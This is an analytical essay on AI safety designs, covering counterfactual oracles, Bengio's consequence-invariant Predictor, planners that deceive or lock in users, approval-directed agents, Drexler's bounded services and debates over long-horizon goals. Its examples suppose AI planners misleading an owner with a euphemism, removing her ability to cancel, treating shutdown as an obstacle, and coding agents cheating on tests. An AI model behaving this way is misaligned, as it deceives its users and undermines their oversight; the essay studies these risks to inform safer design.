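Designers can also keep the rule but stop readers from affecting the score. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle accordingly.

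An oracle gives an answer o to predict a quantity F, and the answer may be erased before anyone reads it. If this erasure, E, happens, the oracle's reward is S(F, o), where S is a proper score. Otherwise the reward is 0. The oracle's best answer is therefore the expected value of F given E, which is the value it would expect if nobody read the answer.

Suppose a bank run is 50% likely if the program publishes nothing. An unread forecast of 0.95 can't frighten anyone, so its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.45² = 0.4525, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. The oracle therefore answers 0.5. Its answer can no longer affect its score by influencing depositors, and when people read the answer, the oracle's episode has already ended.

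The main drawback is that the oracle describes what would happen without its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle correctly predicted that a company would make 10 without a published forecast, publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 13. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

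This is no drawback for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because readers then act to prevent the harm. But it is a serious drawback for the umbrella shop, because if the owner would order 40 umbrellas without a forecast, the oracle predicts sales of 40 even if customers would buy 100.

Training is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, users must ask about a hundred questions to give the oracle one training example. The automatic system must be able to judge the answer and be safe from tampering. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer.

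After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expected them to, it would predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, and that answer could influence the event. People may therefore have to go without an answer to an urgent question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model world the system uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer. The quality of the answers then depends on how well the system can model a world in which nobody reads them.

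Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered restricting an oracle to a short list of answers that its designers think are safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to talk people into something dangerous, but even a one-word "yes" could start a bank run. They think the worst questions for such an oracle are those where naming an unlikely possibility can make it likely.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

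Yoshua Bengio and his co-workers are trying to train a predictor that doesn't choose its answers by their effects, even though people read them. This predictor, which they called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would explain evidence and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They acknowledged that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable, and that even a pure predictor might in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

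*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal design. Its Predictor aims at the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given a fixed set of records and some initial assumptions about what is likely. The records keep facts separate from claims. If a newspaper writes that a bank is failing, the records show that the newspaper wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This separation is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating people, including their goals.

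Its training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice of which version to keep may reward a Predictor for what its answers would cause. This rules out the company's public test of its two forecasters. Developers may later add the observed results of a forecast to the data for another training run, but only as more evidence for the next Predictor to explain.

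The Predictor still has to forecast its own influence. Bengio and colleagues would train it to treat a published forecast as an outside intervention. If asked how likely a run is when a forecast of 0.5 is published, it should answer 0.5, and for a forecast of 0.95 it should answer 0.95. Both forecasts are fixed points. A separate program called the scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer forecast. The scaffold can also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

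This handles the bank example well, but it moves the world-directed objective into the scaffold instead of removing it. The scaffold compares forecasts by what they would cause, and someone has to decide what counts as safer. People can at least read and change this rule, whereas a plain accuracy score would favour the bank run even though nobody chose that outcome.

Bengio and colleagues also propose a mathematical test of consequence-invariance. It swaps future outcomes that the initial assumptions treat as equally likely, and checks that training would proceed the same way. They illustrate it with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where forecasting a move to the right makes that move more likely. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 while making perfectly accurate forecasts. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror images can't do this, because it would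 have to steer equally towards −5. But it could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the test doesn't rule out steering towards an outcome that the swap leaves unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem is that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, but they haven't measured them. Their argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. A single honest forecast can start a bank run without such errors, so protection against that harm has to come from the scaffold.

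The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on the Predictor, or several Predictors that influence one another. The paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished method, and reports no experiments. The design also gives up two things that make current systems capable, because it doesn't start from an existing language model and it rules out reinforcement learning towards results in the world.

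Some critics doubt that the distinction between a predictor and an agent is real. One reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone calls its outputs "moves". This is a good argument against relying on labels, but a weaker one against consequence-invariance, which is about how developers train and select the program. For example, two bank forecasters may both call their output a probability, even though only one of them chooses the number based on the score it will earn after publication.

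*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI, and that its training method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people ask how a predictor helps when the world wants agents. His short-term answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail, since blocking a bad action only requires predicting how likely the action is to cause harm.

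*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. If the Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, it would be unclear why anyone should use the untrusted agent. This is a strong objection to relying on the guardrail alone. It matters less if the Predictor works alongside other, partly independent controls, as *AI Safety* (2026) recommends, because a filter that misses some harmful requests can still block others.

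## Plans chosen for their predicted effects

People ask for a plan in order to carry it out, so a plan's effects on the world are more intentional than a forecast's. But the umbrella shop's planner, like Karnofsky's tool, ranks plans by their predicted results, so what actually happens in the shop can't change the scores.

Suppose customers stop believing weather forecasts in shop windows. A planning program with a fixed model of a shop's customers still ranks its plans as before, as an output-directed objective requires. The ranking changes when the shop's owner updates the model, as she wants it to. The program chooses plans for their predicted effects on the world, but its objective is not world-directed.

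### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky allowed that a planner that only makes suggestions might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that it was simple or obviously safe. He also doubted that software naturally takes this form. A car, for example, corrects a skid without asking its driver. He identified four parts of Karnofsky's program that nobody had explained how to build: the part that works out what the user wants, the model that predicts outcomes, the search for a good plan, and the report.

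Karnofsky's code loops through every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that harder problems need much cleverer searches. For the Rubik's Cube, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original computer science. Because it couldn't check every plan, its answer would also depend on which plans its search could generate easily.

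Explaining a plan to the user is also difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation was based on a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A planner might output a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

Designers might respond by having the program choose its explanation as well as its plan. They would then need a standard for judging explanations, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious ones go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and ends his life, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. This answer does well if explanations are judged by their accuracy. If they are judged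 by how good the outcome is for the user, the program may tell him something false that leads to a better outcome. If they are judged by how happy he ends up, the program may persuade him to take drugs.

Karnofsky's program just displays the winning action, but in Yudkowsky's examples the program also chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A fixed-format report listing the plan's steps and predicted results avoids this problem but may be impossible to understand. That risk is small with a sales plan, but with the DNA sequence the user would have to approve the plan on trust. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't made much progress in saying exactly what people gain by approving an AI's suggestion before it is carried out.

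### Harmful plans and attempts to get them adopted

A planner can print a harmful plan, and it can also try to get its plan adopted, for example by hiding the drawbacks. These dangers have different causes. Suppose the shop sells 80 umbrellas a month if the owner rejects the plan. The candidate plans are a discount and a false rain forecast in the window, and the planner can describe the forecast plainly or give it a nicer name.

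| What the planner prints | Sales if the owner carries it out | Chance that she adopts it | Expected sales after she reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discount | 110 | 90% | 107 |
| A false forecast, described plainly | 140 | 20% | 92 |
| A false forecast, called a "weather awareness display" | 140 | 80% | 128 |

A planner scored on the sales that would result if the owner carried out the plan will put the false forecast first. The nicer name doesn't raise its score, because both descriptions score 140. If its format calls for a plain description, the owner will probably see the problem and refuse.

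If a planner is scored on expected sales after someone reads its plan, it will choose the nicer name. It can also raise its score by learning which objections the reader tends to raise and how to overcome them. So a planner may output a harmful plan whenever harmful plans score well, but pushing for adoption improves its score only if the score depends on adoption.

Ignoring adoption is sometimes worse. If both planners must describe their plans plainly, the one scored on expected sales proposes the discount, which scores 107 to the false forecast's 92 because the owner dislikes lying. The planner that ignores adoption still proposes the false forecast. Making the score depend on adoption therefore makes proposals more acceptable to the owner if the planner can't deceive the owner, but it makes them more deceptive if the planner can.

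In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a similar distinction on Discord, in a conversation moderated by Soares. Ngo separated the problem of how someone could reach a goal from that of how to manipulate the person who will carry out the plan. He asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the first problem and 1% on manipulation.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not divide its thinking this way. He added that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. His point about the division fits the planner scored on expected sales, because misleading the owner is another way for it to sell umbrellas. It doesn't fit the planner scored on the sales that would result if she carried out the plan, because misleading her doesn't change that score.

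It may be hard to train a system that has only this second kind of objective. Yudkowsky warned that training a system to plan for hypothetical situations might produce one that cared about more than those situations. Developers could also make adoption part of the score by keeping the planner whose plans owners adopt most often, much as the company's public test selected the forecaster that caused bank runs.

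Even a planner that gains nothing from having its plans adopted may produce a plan that takes control away from its user. Suppose a sales campaign brings in 140 sales if the owner finishes it and 90 if she cancels halfway, which she does 30% of the time. The campaign's predicted sales are 0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 90 = 125. A contract that she can't cancel would cost the equivalent of 5 sales but guarantee that she finishes, raising the prediction to 135. If the planner predicts what will happen once she starts the campaign, it will include the contract. If it assumes that she completes every step, the campaign scores 140 without the contract and 135 with it, so the planner will leave the contract out.

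Soares also argued in his notes on the discussion that a plan that reliably reaches a difficult target has to correct its course when something gets in the way, like a laser that has to stay on target through fog and mirrors. People who shut the system down or redirect it are also obstacles to the plan, but we want the plan to let them succeed. In the shop, letting the owner cancel requires the planner to ignore the chance that she will, which also leaves the plan poorly prepared if she does.

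### Whether most plans that work are dangerous

The contract is an example of a harmful step that makes a plan more likely to work. Some writers argue that such steps are so common in successful plans for very hard goals that the kind of system producing the plan hardly matters.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that only writes down plans for people to look at, Yudkowsky asked how it would choose the plans. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligence sending DNA strings for nanomachines directly to a laboratory and people retyping those strings into an email. He also suggested imagining a faulty time machine that has no mind and outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the outputs could get them killed without the machine wanting anything.

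Ngo then described a planner that takes a made-up situation and a goal and prints a plan that would work in that situation. In his view, such a planner reasons about consequences but does not choose its own words as a means to a goal. Yudkowsky agreed that the design made sense and said it might be noticeably less dangerous. But he pointed out that someone could give it the real world as its situation. He wrote that such a planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from acting on its plans, much as Tallinn had told Karnofsky a decade earlier.

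Rob Bensinger made a more general argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He claimed that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. He reasoned that such a project would need knowledge and technology with many other dangerous uses, and that the plan would be more likely to work if it gathered resources and removed threats. People are both a resource and a possible threat. Bensinger concluded that the danger is "in the task itself".

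Turner quoted this passage in a 2026 reply. He pointed out that it concerns most plans that achieve one hard goal, not most goals, so it is not about instrumental convergence. Turner accepted that reality determines which plans would work, but argued that it doesn't determine which plan an AI will choose. He imagined standing in a hallway between a room of apples and a room of bananas, with one-way doors and only a few minutes to spare. The layout prevents a person from getting both fruits but doesn't determine which room they will enter.

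Turner uses the term "alignment tax" for the chance of success that a planner gives up by staying safe. If the false forecast has a 90% chance of meeting the shop's sales target and the best honest plan has a 70% chance, the tax is 20 percentage points. The customers and the weather determine this number. Whether the planner accepts the lower chance depends on its "psychology", Turner's broad term for its goals, its search method and anything else that affects its choice.

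Bensinger's argument has two premises:

1. Most plans that achieve a sufficiently hard goal would do enormous harm.
2. The plan an AI produces for such a goal will be much like a random draw from the plans that would work.

It follows that the AI's plan will probably do enormous harm. Turner's premises are different:

1. The world determines what each plan would do, but the AI's search and preferences help determine which plan it produces.
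2. Two AI systems with different searches or preferences can produce different plans for the same goal.

It follows that facts about plans alone can't show that an AI will produce a dangerous one.

The two arguments are compatible. Turner's is a good answer to anyone who leaves out Bensinger's second premise, and the phrase "in the task itself" suggests leaving it out. But Bensinger states a version of that premise in the next section of his essay, which Turner does not quote. He writes that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Yudkowsky also accepts that how plans are found matters, since he refers to plans that are easy to invent. So the disagreement is about whether AI plans will resemble randomly sampled ones.

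Bensinger's reason is that people are used to plans that are weak or that come from other people, who share many of their values and ways of thinking. An AI need not share these, even if its developers train it to imitate people, because a system can predict people well without working as they do. He admits in a note that neither random plans nor the plans of brilliant humans are a particularly good model of machine learning. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training doesn't draw at random from all the solutions that fit the data, but favours simple ones. The objection is fair, but a simple plan may still be harmful.

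A reader of Turner's reply defended the use of counting with an analogy. If someone closes the door between two equal, connected containers of gas, more than 55% of the particles will almost never end up on one side. When an ordinary person closes the door, a good explanation for this is that only a tiny share of the possible arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door very quickly could in principle produce such an arrangement. The reader left open whether AI developers are more like the person or the device.

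The number of harmful plans can greatly affect the risk, even when the planner filters out most of them. Suppose 1,000 plans would meet the shop's very high sales target, and 990 of them are harmful. A plan chosen at random then has a 99% chance of being harmful. If the planner filters out 99% of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones, about ten of each remain, and a random choice is still harmful about half the time.

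The result is worse if the planner picks the best-selling plan that passes the filter and every harmful plan sells more than the harmless ones. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all 990 harmful plans is about 1 in 20,000, so the planner will almost certainly print one. But a planner that starts with what shopkeepers normally do, and stops at the first plan that meets the target, may never consider a harmful plan.

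Turner is therefore right that the outcome depends on the planner. But when most plans that work are harmful, a planner that searches widely needs an extremely good filter. Turner suggests a weaker claim that someone might defend, that training hard for success will by default produce planners that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans. Nobody has measured the share of harmful plans for a goal like brain emulation. For ordinary sales targets, the share is presumably far below 99%, since shopkeepers routinely meet them without hurting anyone.

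### Scoring plans by approval

Another way to avoid harmful plans is to stop ranking plans by their outcomes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action that an overseer would rate most highly if she considered it at length. In the shop, the overseer is the owner, who can mark a plan down for anything she dislikes in it. Her rating does not depend on how the plan turns out.

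Suppose that, after thinking it over, the owner would score each plan by its predicted sales, subtracting 50 points if it deceives customers. The discount would score 110 and the false forecast 90, so the planner would print the discount. Calling the forecast a "weather awareness display" wouldn't raise its score, because she would still recognize it as deceptive.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that a system that selects plans because they get people to press "approve" is still selecting for an outcome. This is a good objection if the score comes from a real button press. A hurried owner might mistake the "weather awareness display" for an honest plan and give it 140, so the planner could get a higher score by misleading her. If the score is instead the rating she would give after careful thought, actually misleading her can't raise it, because that rating is hypothetical. But the program has to predict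 that rating, and its developers would probably have to train it on her actual ratings. If nice names have often fooled her, the program may learn to predict high ratings for plans with nice names.

Carlsmith objects in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that hypothetical approval may itself direct an AI to cause some outcome. This objection applies even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose the owner would approve of whatever sells the most umbrellas. The false forecast then scores 140 and the discount 110, the same as when her approval wasn't part of the scoring. If she also considered the risk that she would cancel a campaign halfway, she would prefer the version with the contract.

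Approval can still improve on a utility function that the designers write in advance, because the owner can object to a lie she sees in a plan without having listed every kind of lie. This helps only as far as she can judge the plan, a limit that also applies to the overseer's approval in MONA. If the plan were a DNA sequence, she couldn't tell what it would do by reading it and would have to rely on the planner's predictions. She would then approve the plan with the best predicted effects.

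## Whether valuable work can be specified by its outputs

A deliverable is something a worker hands over and a client can judge on receipt, such as a plan that an owner reads before approving it. If people could buy most of the work they value as deliverables, they could get it from AI systems whose objectives don't depend on what happens after delivery. Only work whose quality shows in later events would be left out.

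Almost all paid work is valuable because of its effects, but clients don't always need to see the effects to grade it. For example, a company might have a contract translated so that a foreign supplier will understand it, and a bilingual lawyer can grade the translation before the supplier reads it. So the question is which tasks a competent judge could grade on delivery, and how much the judge would miss.

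### Twelve jobs and five scoring rules

The five ways of scoring the umbrella shop's program also apply to ordinary jobs.

| What the score measures | Jobs that people usually grade this way |
|---|---|
| The output's own features | Proving a theorem; drawing up an exam timetable; writing a program that must pass a fixed set of tests |
| Its fit to fixed facts | Translating a contract; transcribing an interview; auditing last year's accounts |
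| Its fit to facts it may influence | Forecasting house prices; estimating whether a borrower will default |
| Its predicted effects | Designing a bridge; planning a delivery route |
| Its actual effects | Managing a pension fund; running a company |

Clients can grade proofs, translations and bridge designs on delivery. For house prices and company profits, they have to wait.

A client can also change how a job is graded. If a publisher pays a translator a share of the book's sales, the translator gains by making the translation more exciting than the original. Conversely, a company that doesn't want an AI manager can buy market reports, lists of options and draft budgets, and grade each one when it arrives.

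Grading work on delivery misses whatever the judge can't see yet. Suppose an inspector passes a new roof that starts to leak in its third winter. A roofer who is paid after the inspection gains nothing from careful work under the tiles. Paying the roofer after ten dry winters would reward that work, but it would also reward anything else that prevents a complaint, such as persuading the owner that the damp comes from the bathroom. The later grade therefore gives the worker a reason to interfere with what happens in those ten years.

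### Tests that grade deliverables, and one that grades money

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then graded an AI system's deliverable against a human's without knowing which was which. At the test's release, the graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the comparisons.

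The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients, in fields such as architecture and video animation. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index was released, the best system passed on 2.5% of the projects. The projects had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven hours for a GDPval task. Both results are a year old, so they are more useful for comparing the tests than for judging current systems.

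Neither test measures what share of all paid work people can grade on delivery. OpenAI chose occupations that consist mostly of computer work and used self-contained tasks from them, which excludes work such as learning what a client really wants or getting departments to agree. Graders can judge a legal brief on delivery without knowing whether it will win the case.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, grades results instead. An AI system runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Its score is its net worth at the end. In the first tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more money on average than a human player. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example when a model misread a delivery schedule and never recovered.

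Andon Labs could hardly have graded each order on delivery, because whether 50 cans is a good order depends on the weather, the price and the next ten orders. A final balance reflects all of this, but it also counts money saved by cheating a supplier the same as money saved by careful ordering.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that bounded services could cover everything people want from AI. He pointed out that people value AI systems for what they do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A changing economy also needs new services, but developing a service is itself a service, made up of tasks such as design, testing and upgrades that AI can gradually automate.

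Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. He meant "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence", so that a general agent with its own aims would add nothing.

His main example is engineering design. One component talks with the client about what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. A shared library stores designs for reuse. None of these components is tasked with improving itself or maximising a utility function over states of the world. The finished design also serves a limited purpose, with limited materials, time and money.

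Drexler applied the same reasoning to curing cancer, which Soares had used as an example of a dangerous goal because it doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody would have a reason to train one system on cancer research as a single task, because the work consists of running experiments, modelling cells, managing projects, reviewing proposals and treating patients. Laws and institutions already require people to oversee the riskiest parts, so a system that avoided this oversight would be doing the job badly.

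Many of these services have output-directed objectives, or rank designs by their predicted effects. But Drexler also counted some agents as services. A self-driving car acts in the world, and its developers judge it by whether it arrives safely. Its objective is world-directed, but it is narrow and ends with the trip. So Drexler argued that bounded objectives are enough, which is easier to defend than the claim that output-directed objectives are enough.

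Drexler's prediction that developers would build such systems from specialised components has held up less well, since a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. This doesn't refute the services model, which describes what a system does, not how it works inside. A general model can provide a bounded service each time someone asks for one.

Drexler himself listed several dangers. Services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build. Competing developers might sell advice that appeals to clients instead of helping them. People could also deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, which he considered a particularly difficult problem. He thought someone would probably build a general agent unless others prevented it. His argument about what people need therefore gives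 little assurance about what they will build.

### Why users may want agents anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be both more valuable to their users and more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI system takes ten hours to analyse a problem and a person takes one hour to check the result. If the system becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes only ten times faster, taking 1.1 hours instead of 11. The person's check then takes up about 91% of the time.

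The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

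Branwen added that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. A driver who asks for directions would rather be at the destination.

These are good reasons to expect companies to let AI systems act without approval, but acting without approval doesn't require a large or long-term objective. A trading program can buy and sell by itself and still have an objective that covers only today's trades with a fixed sum of money. Power that lasts beyond today wouldn't help it meet that objective, though the program may still do a lot of damage. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted before its staff could work out what had gone wrong.

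Speed also matters less for the decisions with the largest effects. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy includes very fast responses. Drexler expected companies and armies to hand over fast decisions to AI, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. For long-term strategy, he argued that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well offer people excellent options. His argument assumes that people can still tell which options are excellent, and advanced chess suggests that they may lose this ability.

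Branwen's second argument is that being able to act makes a system better at thinking. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting helps. Branwen listed many choices that improve learning, such as which part of an image to examine closely, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiment to run next. For instance, a medical trial that analyses results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need.

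Many of these choices take place inside the computation. A program that chooses to re-examine one corner of an X-ray is still scored on whether its diagnosis matches the disease the patient already has. Money is no more useful to it than to a chess program that chooses to search one line of play more deeply.

Choices about collecting new data are different because the program's score then depends on which records it obtains. Suppose the shop's program estimates last year's umbrella sales with an average error of 20 umbrellas. If it can choose ten customers to phone, it might cut the error to 5 by picking the ones it has the least data on. But it now also has a use for an eleventh call, a faster computer and the supplier's confidential files, even though nothing it does can change last year's sales. In a causal diagram, a path runs from the decision to phone someone, through the data and the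 estimate, to the score.

An objective that scores an estimate by its fit to fixed facts is output-directed only if the data are fixed as well. Karnofsky's tool met this condition because it treated its data set as given. Branwen argues that the condition is a disadvantage, because a program that needs a person to approve every request for data learns more slowly than a rival that collects its own.

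How much this matters depends on where a system's intelligence comes from. Language models get much of theirs from predicting text that people have written, which requires no action in the world. But Branwen noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to imitate agents from this kind of training alone, because its training text was full of people pursuing goals.

Long-term jobs like being a CEO seem the hardest to specify by their outputs. Ngo wrote in his 2020 report that an AI system doing such work would need the ability and the motivation to choose between actions based on their worldwide consequences over years or decades. He expected researchers to aim for this deliberately, because some important applications rely on it. He also thought that a question-answering system might be far more useful if it aimed to improve people's understanding instead of just giving accurate answers.

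The ability is clearly necessary, because somebody has to foresee that a cheap factory will become a problem in year six. The motivation is less clearly necessary. A board could ask an AI system for six ways to expand, with the predicted costs and risks of each, and choose one itself. The board would have to repeat this whenever the situation changed, and it might choose badly. The company would make less profit than a rival whose AI ran everything, but how much less depends on how often a decision is both urgent and important.

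Carlsmith's position is between Drexler's and Ngo's. He expects demand for AI systems that plan years ahead but sees no strong commercial case for unbounded horizons. Investors also discount distant profits. At 10% a year, a pound of profit in 50 years is worth less than a penny today, so an owner would pay little extra for an AI whose goals extended into the next century.

### Why a long task is not a long horizon

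AI systems are completing longer tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures this with a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the figure at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the most its tasks can reliably measure.

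METR's time horizon measures how much work a system can do, not how far into the future its objective extends. Either can be long while the other is short.

A proof might take a mathematician a month, but a program that finds one may rank candidate steps only by whether they lead to a valid proof. Nothing that happens after it prints the proof then affects the score. Deciding whether to sign a 30-year lease on a shop takes a person a minute, so METR would count the task as very short. A program that makes this decision by predicting the shop's total profit over the lease still has a horizon of 30 years.

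A longer task can require an objective with a longer time horizon when the task involves acting in the world. If a system works on a project for a year and its score depends on the result, its objective has to count consequences up to a year ahead. The system also has more time to gain power and use it. But the horizon only has to extend to the end of the task, and a long task that consists of thinking may not require a long horizon at all.

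### Long tasks and "wanting"

Soares argued for a closer connection in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people had seen that language models didn't seem to want much and concluded that the old worries about agents were mistaken. Soares replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two facts were closely linked.

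Soares defined wanting by behaviour: a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Soares made no claim about what such a system would feel or how it would work inside. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

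He argued that a system that succeeds at long tasks must keep returning to its target, which is what he means by "wanting". Long tasks take place in a large world that keeps producing surprises, and a system that drifts towards a new target after each surprise won't reliably reach the old one. He added that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but humans came to want things like good food and friends, and later invented birth control. He concluded that developers who try to shut down a system that is very good at overcoming obstacles will be one more obstacle for it to overcome.

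The first part is convincing largely because it follows from the definition. The conclusion also requires the system to treat every kind of interference as an obstacle. Soares himself gives a chess program as an example of wanting, because it reaches checkmate whatever its opponent does, but the same program takes no account of someone reaching for the power switch. Likewise, a shop program that finds a new supplier whenever one fails has to handle supplier failures well. Whether it also works around an owner who cancels the order depends on whether its objective counts the cancellation as a loss.

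Some readers made a related point about language models. Suppose a person or a simple script repeatedly asks a model for the next step towards some target, given everything that has gone wrong so far, and carries out each answer. The combined system keeps returning to the target, so it wants it in Soares's sense. But the model only answers questions, and it would help with the opposite target just as readily.

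A later reviewer of Soares's essay agreed that the link was real, but called it obvious and listed three ways disaster might still be avoided. An AI system could want to finish a long task but want even more to act with integrity. Its wants could work in a way that never makes betraying its developers attractive to it, even in new situations. Or people could decide not to build systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, despite the economic pressure to build them.

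The dispute resumed in 2025 over *The Problem*, an essay in which MIRI set out its case that advanced AI would be catastrophic. A critic replied in *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* that the argument discards information halfway through. The critic compares this to reasoning that a stranger probably has more than a million children, because the number of children is a non-negative 32-bit integer and almost all such integers are greater than a million. Both premises are true, but the reasoning ignores that the number counts children.

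The critic then considered an AI system that builds football stadiums:

1. The system deals with unreliable suppliers and difficult planning authorities, so it shows many goal-directed behaviours.
2. Goal-directed agents in general have reason to eliminate anyone who threatens them.
3. Therefore the stadium builder will probably try to eliminate such people.

The second step applies to goal-directed agents in general and makes no use of the stadium example. Imagining the builder at work shows that it must negotiate and make trade-offs, but not that it must eliminate anyone.

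The critic said the argument could be repaired in two ways. The builder might have to work while under attack, as military systems would, or sufficiently intelligent systems might pick up the habits of agents in general, even when their tasks don't require them. The critic doubted the second, partly from experience with AI systems that write code. These systems try hard to make the code pass its tests and sometimes cheat, but the critic had never seen one persuade a user to accept an easier specification. That is one person's experience, and a system could learn to persuade users this way later.

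One reader tried to defend MIRI's argument with probabilities. Suppose 99% of goal-directed systems are dangerous, but half of the goal-directed systems that carry out long tasks are safe. Since only 1% of goal-directed systems are safe, systems that carry out long tasks can make up at most 0.01/0.5 = 2% of the total. The reader thought this figure was absurdly low, since long tasks are the standard example of goal-directed behaviour, and concluded that most systems that carry them out must be dangerous too.

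The calculation is right, but the 99% figure needs a basis. The critic answered that it comes from imagining a vague collection of possible agents, in which any particular useful behaviour is rare anyway. Ngo and his reader ran into the same problem when they disagreed about how common dangerous goals are.

Other readers objected to the choice of example. Building a stadium has an end point, so one reader suggested imagining an AI that runs the stadium and maximises its income. That AI could use control of the whole economy to make everyone buy tickets. Another pointed out that people already know how to build stadiums and can check the result, which may not be true of tasks like eliminating all disease. Both objections limit what the example shows, but the first also partly supports the critic, because the danger it describes comes from an objective with no limit on time or amount rather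 than from the length or difficulty of the task.

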